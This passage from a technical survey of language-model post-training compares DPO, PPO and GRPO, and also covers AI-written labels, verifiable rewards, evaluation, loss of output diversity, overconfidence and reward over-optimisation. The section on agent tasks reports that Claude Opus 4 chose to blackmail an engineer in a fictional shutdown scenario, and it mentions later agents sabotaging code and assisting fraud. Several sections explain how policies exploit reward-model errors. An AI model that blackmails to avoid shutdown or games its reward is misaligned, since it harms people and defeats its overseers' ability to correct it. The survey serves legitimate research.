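Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons mostly favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO, once tuned with large batches and normalised advantages, beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming.

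*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods by training a 13-billion-parameter model with each of them on five datasets. On average, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data made a larger difference, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

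These studies changed both the loss and the source of the responses, because PPO trains on the current policy's responses while standard DPO uses a fixed set. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics, using an automatic check of the answers, and separately on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model. In their online version of DPO, the current policy generates several responses, and the DPO loss is applied to a better and a worse one, chosen using the check or reward model.

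| Training | Model that writes the responses | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Current policy | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Current policy | 58.1 | 59.1 |

AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark, judged here by GPT-4o with a correction for length. Offline DPO gained 6.3 points in mathematics and 7.4 on chat. Using fresh responses added another 5.0 points in mathematics and 23.4 on chat. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO. In mathematics, refreshing the copy of the model that generates responses only every 100 updates worked just as well (58.9%), which lets developers generate responses in large parallel batches, but on chat that interval made training unstable. The experiments used a single starting model. No person judged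 the chat responses, so the results show how well each method optimises a reward more than how much people would like the responses.

The exact form of the loss seems to matter little. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, scored 11.5 points lower. At 7 billion parameters SimPO came first, so rankings from small models are a poor guide to larger ones. A version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but Li did not run it on the larger models. On harder problems, all the methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other.

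### Why fresh responses help

It is not obvious why fresh responses should help. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons it was trained on, so its scores for new responses cannot add any more.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations on a summarisation task. They ran DPO with identical settings on the original human comparisons and on new pairs of summaries. To make each new pair, the model wrote 25 summaries of a text, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons picked the best and worst. Training on the new pairs gave better policies, and even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts added almost nothing, so having more data does not explain the gain.

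They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn an accurate rule from a limited number of comparisons, and sampling turns that rule into a policy, while offline DPO has to learn the harder skill directly. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. This evidence is indirect, and they present the idea as the hypothesis that held up best in their tests. Fresh responses also help more directly. In Xu and colleagues' example, a policy that drifted towards the third response would soon write it during training, and the reward model could give it a low score.

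Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyzed the statistical error in a simple case with two-token responses. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while a policy trained by DPO must also learn, at the first token, how well the rest is likely to turn out. If people's preferences depend on k of d possible features, the reward model's squared error with n comparisons shrinks roughly as k ln d / n, and DPO's as d/n. For 100 relevant features out of 10,000, the reward model's squared error is about a tenth of DPO's, ignoring constants. But DPO does better when the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences and the policy is not, and their small experiments were consistent with this.

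A poor reward model can also cancel the benefit of fresh data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO raised scores by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to a reward model built separately from the policy, whose biases the policy learned to exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues also used an off-the-shelf reward model and got large gains, so building the reward model separately cannot be the whole explanation.

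Developers often combine the methods. In *Thomson* (2026), two rounds of DPO prepare the model for reinforcement learning. On held-out tasks of the kind used in that reinforcement learning, the model's best response out of several earned a higher reward after DPO than before, for every number of responses tested.

### Labels written by a language model

Comparisons are slow to collect from people, and for some qualities a language model can make them instead by following written instructions. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm.

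The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a principle drawn from a short list, and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and a language model reads them with one of the principles and chooses the better. The label is the probability it gives to each choice. If it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, the reward model's loss is

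L = −0.8 ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 ln σ(r(B) − r(A)),

which is lowest when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above B. Anthropic added human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Anthropic still uses a version of this. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

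AI labels can work at least as well as human ones on benchmarks. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model that scored several qualities separately. Its 61,000 comparisons gave an average score of 61.0, against 58.1 for 159,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, but the two datasets also had different prompts and responses. In the study's most closely matched pair, two datasets from one project, the AI-labelled dataset led by only 0.7 points and had twice as many comparisons. Language models also judge some of the benchmarks, which may favour policies trained on a language model's preferences.

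People still have a role, but earlier in the process. They write the principles, decide which takes priority when two conflict, and check a sample of the labels against their own judgement. Because a few sentences of principles can affect millions of comparisons, a vague principle does more damage than a careless labeller. The labelling model has usually been trained on human feedback itself, so it may pass on the errors of the people who gave that feedback.

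Some recent projects collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy on the prompts from Anthropic's human comparisons, without the labellers' choices, and scored the policy's responses with an existing open reward model.

### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

While developing R1, the model that made verifiable rewards widely known, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. The company applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without any demonstrations. One reward came from a program that checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran submitted code against tests. A second reward encouraged the model to mark its reasoning separately from its answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it expected the policy to exploit them during a long training run.

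In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps without being shown how. But its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and the reward for correct answers did nothing to prevent either problem.

R1 itself therefore went through four stages, which Lambert summarises as fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, rejection sampling, and a final round of reinforcement learning. In that final round, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks for reasoning tasks and used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests.

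Verifiable rewards suit tasks where a program can recognise good results and rarely passes bad ones. Even in mathematics, only some problems qualify. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, which a program cannot check by comparing answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Their checker also had to accept 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their training data.

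Requests for fiction, advice or summaries still need a learned reward or a judge, because a program cannot check tone or the choice of what to leave out.

Skill on one kind of task does not reliably carry over to the other. Lanchantin and colleagues continued training their models with online DPO on both kinds:

| Training data | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
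| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat last gave the best chat results but erased the gains in mathematics. Mixing chat and mathematics kept nearly all of the gains in both. *Rufus-Air* nevertheless put RLHF last, to limit how long the policy could exploit a learned reward. It used a filtered set of prompts because training on the full set noticeably weakened the model's coding.

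### Choosing a method

The last two rows of this table describe sources of reward, so a developer can combine them with most of the methods in the rows above.

| Method | What it needs | Computing cost | Where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A reward model | No policy training, but n responses for every answer | Few users, or a quick trial of a reward model |
| Rejection sampling | A reward model or automatic check | n responses per training prompt, then fine-tuning | A starting model that already succeeds fairly often |
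| Offline DPO | A fixed set of comparisons, preferably of the starting model's responses | Lowest of the preference methods, with no sampling during training | Small budgets, or preparation for reinforcement learning |
| Online or semi-online DPO | A reward model or check that can judge new responses | Sampling throughout, but no value function | Tasks where offline DPO has stopped helping |
| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | Comparisons refreshed as the policy improves | High, and highest for PPO | Open-ended tasks where quality justifies the cost |
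| AI labels | Clear principles, a capable judge and human spot checks | One judgement by a language model per comparison | Qualities that people can describe in writing |
| Verifiable rewards | Known answers, tests or rules | Cheap checks, but often very long sampling | Mathematics, code and instructions a program can check |

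## Checking whether the training worked

A rising reward-model score may mean only that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. The score also doesn't measure anything the labellers never compared, such as whether the policy can still translate French.

Developers therefore need checks that played no part in training. The most direct is a blind comparison, in which people choose between two responses without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model. Other checks cover problems that people easily overlook when reading responses. A program can test whether responses obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Questions that invite popular misconceptions test truthfulness, and provocative prompts test for harmful output. Running standard benchmarks before and after training shows whether the model has lost skills.

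### How OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT covered all of this ground. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare the models' responses to prompts from the held-out customers. These are the results for models with 175 billion parameters:

| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71 ± 4% |
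| The supervised model, trained on demonstrations only | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a set of standard language tasks phrased as instructions | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar set | 79 ± 4% |

The 85% is the best-known figure, but it overstates the effect of RLHF because GPT-3 had not been trained to answer requests. The 73% comes closer to measuring what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added.

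Human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The smaller model was better at doing what customers asked, but it was still less capable. With sample translations in their prompts, InstructGPT scored 27.7 on translating French into English and GPT-3 scored 39.9.

The preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the labellers who helped train it. The second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also split their training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Both tests used labellers from the same two vendors, so they provide little evidence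 of how other kinds of users would judge.

InstructGPT was much more truthful than GPT-3. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which can lead a model to repeat a myth. According to an automatic grader, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, and the largest InstructGPT did so 69% of the time, though Ouyang and colleagues more cautiously say the rate about doubled. In tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the supplied text, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

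Truth scores can be misleading when used alone. When InstructGPT was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 82% of its answers were true but only 49% were both true and informative.

The results on harmful output were weaker. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request it was no better, and when asked to be biased and offensive it was worse, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.29. It followed both kinds of instruction more closely than GPT-3 did. It also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

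### Lost skills and the pretraining mix

Training with PPO alone made the model worse at several standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning, and "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained this way. The objective becomes

J(π) + γ × average of ln π(text) over pretraining documents,

where J(π) is the penalised reward and γ sets the weight of the added term. For each small batch, the program computes the PPO gradient and the ordinary pretraining gradient and adds them together. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time.

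The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with sample questions in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
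| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mix recovered most of the losses and barely changed labellers' preferences. It was somewhat less truthful than PPO alone, which had scored 75% on TruthfulQA. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no sample questions. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO, and the mix raised it only to 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss.

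OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β, the KL coefficient, to as much as 100 times its usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

### Less varied responses

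Post-training also tends to make a model's responses more alike, which matters for fiction, brainstorming and any method that samples many attempts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a supervised model with 7 billion parameters to a version trained further with PPO-based RLHF. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though a third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted each other, showed no real difference.

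Increasing β again did not help, and it reduced variety further. Although its outputs were less varied, the RLHF model won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than the supervised model did. In a separate test on instructions, its lead was largest on those least like the training data.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage at which a model's responses lose variety. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage, and sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. They measured variety by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between the lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

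| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss of diversity here, especially in Think, whose demonstrations came from only two other models. This does not contradict Kirk and colleagues, who measured how much diversity RLHF removes after the supervised stage. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so the experiment did not test training against a reward model.

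Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, compared with only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

Recent commercial models can give very similar answers to the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and they had no human answers for comparison. They argue that earlier work overstated the sameness, partly because any two answers to one prompt resemble each other, and they found that changing the prompt reliably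 increased variety. They did not test pretrained versions of these models, so the uniformity can't be attributed to RLHF in particular.

Changes to the training can also restore some variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 16.7% more variety than ordinary RLHF on a model with 2 billion parameters and 6.2% more on one with 7 billion.

### Overconfidence

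A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group. A model that was always 80% confident and right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.20.

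Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D. Average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The increase in error varied a lot between models. Error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama 3.1 they tested, and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma 3. When they gave the post-trained models the questions as plain text, without the chat format, the average error was still 0.19.

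They also asked the models directly how confident they were in a given answer. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the chat presented the answer as the model's own than when the user supplied the same answer. The size of the gap depended on how they asked. A calibration test can therefore give quite different results depending on who appears to have written the answer.

The training objectives help explain the overconfidence. Suppose a model's evidence makes answer A 70% likely to be right and answer B 30%. If the model gives A probability p, its average pretraining penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. If it gets one point for each correct answer, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Training on reward therefore moves the model towards certainty, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. *Calibration as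 a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models that had been through several kinds of post-training, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of each. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was clearly not. This fits the explanation above, although the comparison covers only one family of models and uses DPO rather than PPO.

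### Chat tests and agent tasks

A model can pass every check in conversation and still behave badly as an agent with tools and a goal of its own. Anthropic found this with its Claude 4 models. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has the means to blackmail one of them. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

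Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of ordinary chat-based RLHF examples without tool use. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. When the company ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the agent scenarios fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

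The reward model missed the same problem, so a developer relying on its scores would have had no warning. Kutasov and colleagues collected transcripts of agent scenarios and used the company's RLHF reward model to pick out good ones for further training. This worked even worse than filtering with a language model told to look for misbehaviour, which reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

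Adding agent scenarios to the tests helps only if developers do not train on close copies of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

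### How precise is a win rate?

Suppose people compare a new policy with the old one on 400 prompts, with one judgement for each, and prefer the new one 232 times. The win rate is 232/400 = 58%. Its standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) = 0.0247,

and the 95% confidence interval is 58% ± 1.96 × 2.47 points, or about 53% to 63%. The new policy is probably better, but perhaps only slightly. With 100 prompts and the same win rate, the interval would run from 48% to 68%, and the test would not settle which policy was better. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 2,400 prompts even to bring the margin of error down to 2 points. Run backwards, the formula shows that InstructGPT's 85 ± 3% has the precision of about 540 independent judgements.

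If three people judge each of the 400 pairs, the 1,200 judgements are not independent, because all three people read the same two responses. The safe course is to average the three judgements for each prompt and keep n at 400.

### AI judges

Collecting thousands of human judgements is expensive, so most evaluations now use a language model as the judge. A model can supply more judgements, which narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make the result more correct, because the interval accounts only for sampling error and not for the judge's biases.

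Judges may favour a response because of where it appears in the pair. If a judge picks the first response 60% of the time, a policy whose responses always come first will appear to lead an equally good one by 20 points. Judging every pair in both orders removes this bias. Length is harder to deal with. Judges often favour longer responses, and Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF tends to produce them. Correcting for length helps, but it can penalise long answers that are better.

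Judge models may also favour text like their own. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a small version of GPT-4.1 preferred the Instruct model's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Instruct had trained on text from GPT models. Most of its advantage was probably real, though, because Think did equally well with demonstrations from other companies' models.

Comparing several judges, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did with their two policies, gives some idea of how large the problem is. Having people judge a few hundred of the same pairs is a better safeguard. If the new policy wins 62% of those pairs according to the AI judge but 55% according to people, the AI judge is overrating it by about 7 percentage points, and using a larger sample from the same judge would not correct the error.

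## When the model exploits errors in the reward

When a reward model overrates a bad response, the policy learns to write that response more often, and the error spreads through its output. Underrating a good response makes the policy write it less often, but this does less harm because the policy usually has other good responses to fall back on. Overrating matters little early in training, when most changes that raise the score also improve the responses. Over-optimisation begins when raising the score no longer improves them.

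An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows both phases. A reference model can write three responses, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Suppose the reward model scores them 2, 1 and 3, so it ranks the two common responses correctly but badly overrates the rare one. Lowering the KL coefficient then shows how stronger optimisation changes the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective.

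| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response (overrated) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| KL coefficient 1 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| KL coefficient 0.5 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 2.12 | 0.77 |
| KL coefficient 0.25 | 30.8% | 0.6% | 68.6% | 2.68 | 0.56 |

The average score rises throughout, while true quality improves slightly and then drops below its starting level. A test on held-out comparisons would do little to reveal this problem, because on pairs drawn from the reference model, this reward model would pick the better of two different responses 92% of the time.

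*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that not every error causes such a fall. For example, if error is independent of quality, and both are normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. The policy then improves half as fast as its score, but it never gets worse. For quality to fall, the errors usually have to grow as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

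### The gold-model experiment

Tracking this fall with human judgements would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They generated pairs of responses and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without noise. They set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

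The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

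The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is d² = 6.25 nats. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Halving β to 0.1 would double the highest gain and move the peak to 25 nats.

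The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is a gain of about 1.8 at about 20 nats. The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantial one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.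 Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be applied to the other.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a policy optimized against a small reward model departs from a large one's judgements, and people's judgements may differ from both.

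Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the highest gold score a policy can reach grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Increasing M from 3,000 to 30,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.83 to 3.21, and a further increase to 300,000 raises it only to 3.55. The rule fitted well (R² of 0.95 to 0.99), although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

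Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats. But the experiments only selected or reweighted sampled responses, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds when PPO trains the policy. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found over-optimisation, with the same rise and fall, in direct methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

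### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already noticed that the reward-model score rose almost in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to a policy changes the reward roughly in proportion to its size, and the divergence roughly in proportion to its square. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and training shifts it to 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.020 nats. Doubling the shift, to 70% and 30%, raises the divergence about fourfold, to 0.082 nats. The change in average reward only doubles, because the average is a weighted sum of two fixed rewards. Reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, as long as the policy stays fairly close to its starting point.

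The straight line describes the score that the policy is trained to raise. To test whether the improvement was real, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the checking model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The two models can share errors, so the gap between their scores may understate how much the policy exploits them.

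Readers could easily see the effects in some of Anthropic's early policies, which recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-trained helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

### What exploitation looks like

Length is the best-measured example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain came from responses getting longer. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length.

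| Preference data | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate after PPO | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers) | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical answers) | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the supervised model, and language models judged the comparisons in place of humans. On WebGPT, length explained 98% of the reward gain. Stack looks better partly because its responses were already near the maximum length.

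The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain its success. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight supervised responses produced answers that averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with useful description.

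Newer reward models depend less on length. *PIKA* (2025) analyzed 5,000 prompts with five responses each and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and score. The highest-scoring response was also the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. These figures come from ordinary samples, though, and training a policy against the reward model can greatly amplify the effect of a mild preference for length.

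Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' bias towards long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one that was either short or wordy. An older model strongly favoured wordy correct answers, but several recent ones picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

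All five models gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone. When the correct answer began with a phrase admitting uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they scored the one stated without hedging higher. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Formatting can work in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, exclamation marks and many paragraphs among the features that reward models may favour. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

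A model's responses can look better while becoming much less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training against a proxy reward made a legal model's answers 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

### Stopping early and penalising divergence

A developer can stop training before quality falls, but the reward-model score doesn't show when to stop. People can compare saved copies of the policy, which is slow, or a second reward model can check them, as in Anthropic's experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same responses, so the second model is more useful if it comes from a different pretraining run. Quality may also start to fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy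 on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run.

Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, and at any given distance the penalty raised only the proxy score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

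Other experiments show the drawbacks of a strong KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the average response shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the new policy won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, responses did not get shorter. *DAPO* (2025) removes the KL penalty when training for long mathematical reasoning, where the policy has to move far from its starting point, and uses a verifiable reward instead of a learned one.

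### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty strongly discourages a model from writing unlikely responses often, but barely discourages it from writing them occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can therefore fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

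Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a worthless response that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If another response has a one-in-a-trillion chance and is overrated by a million points, the policy can gain the same 10 points by writing it once in 100,000 responses, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and giving users no better answers.

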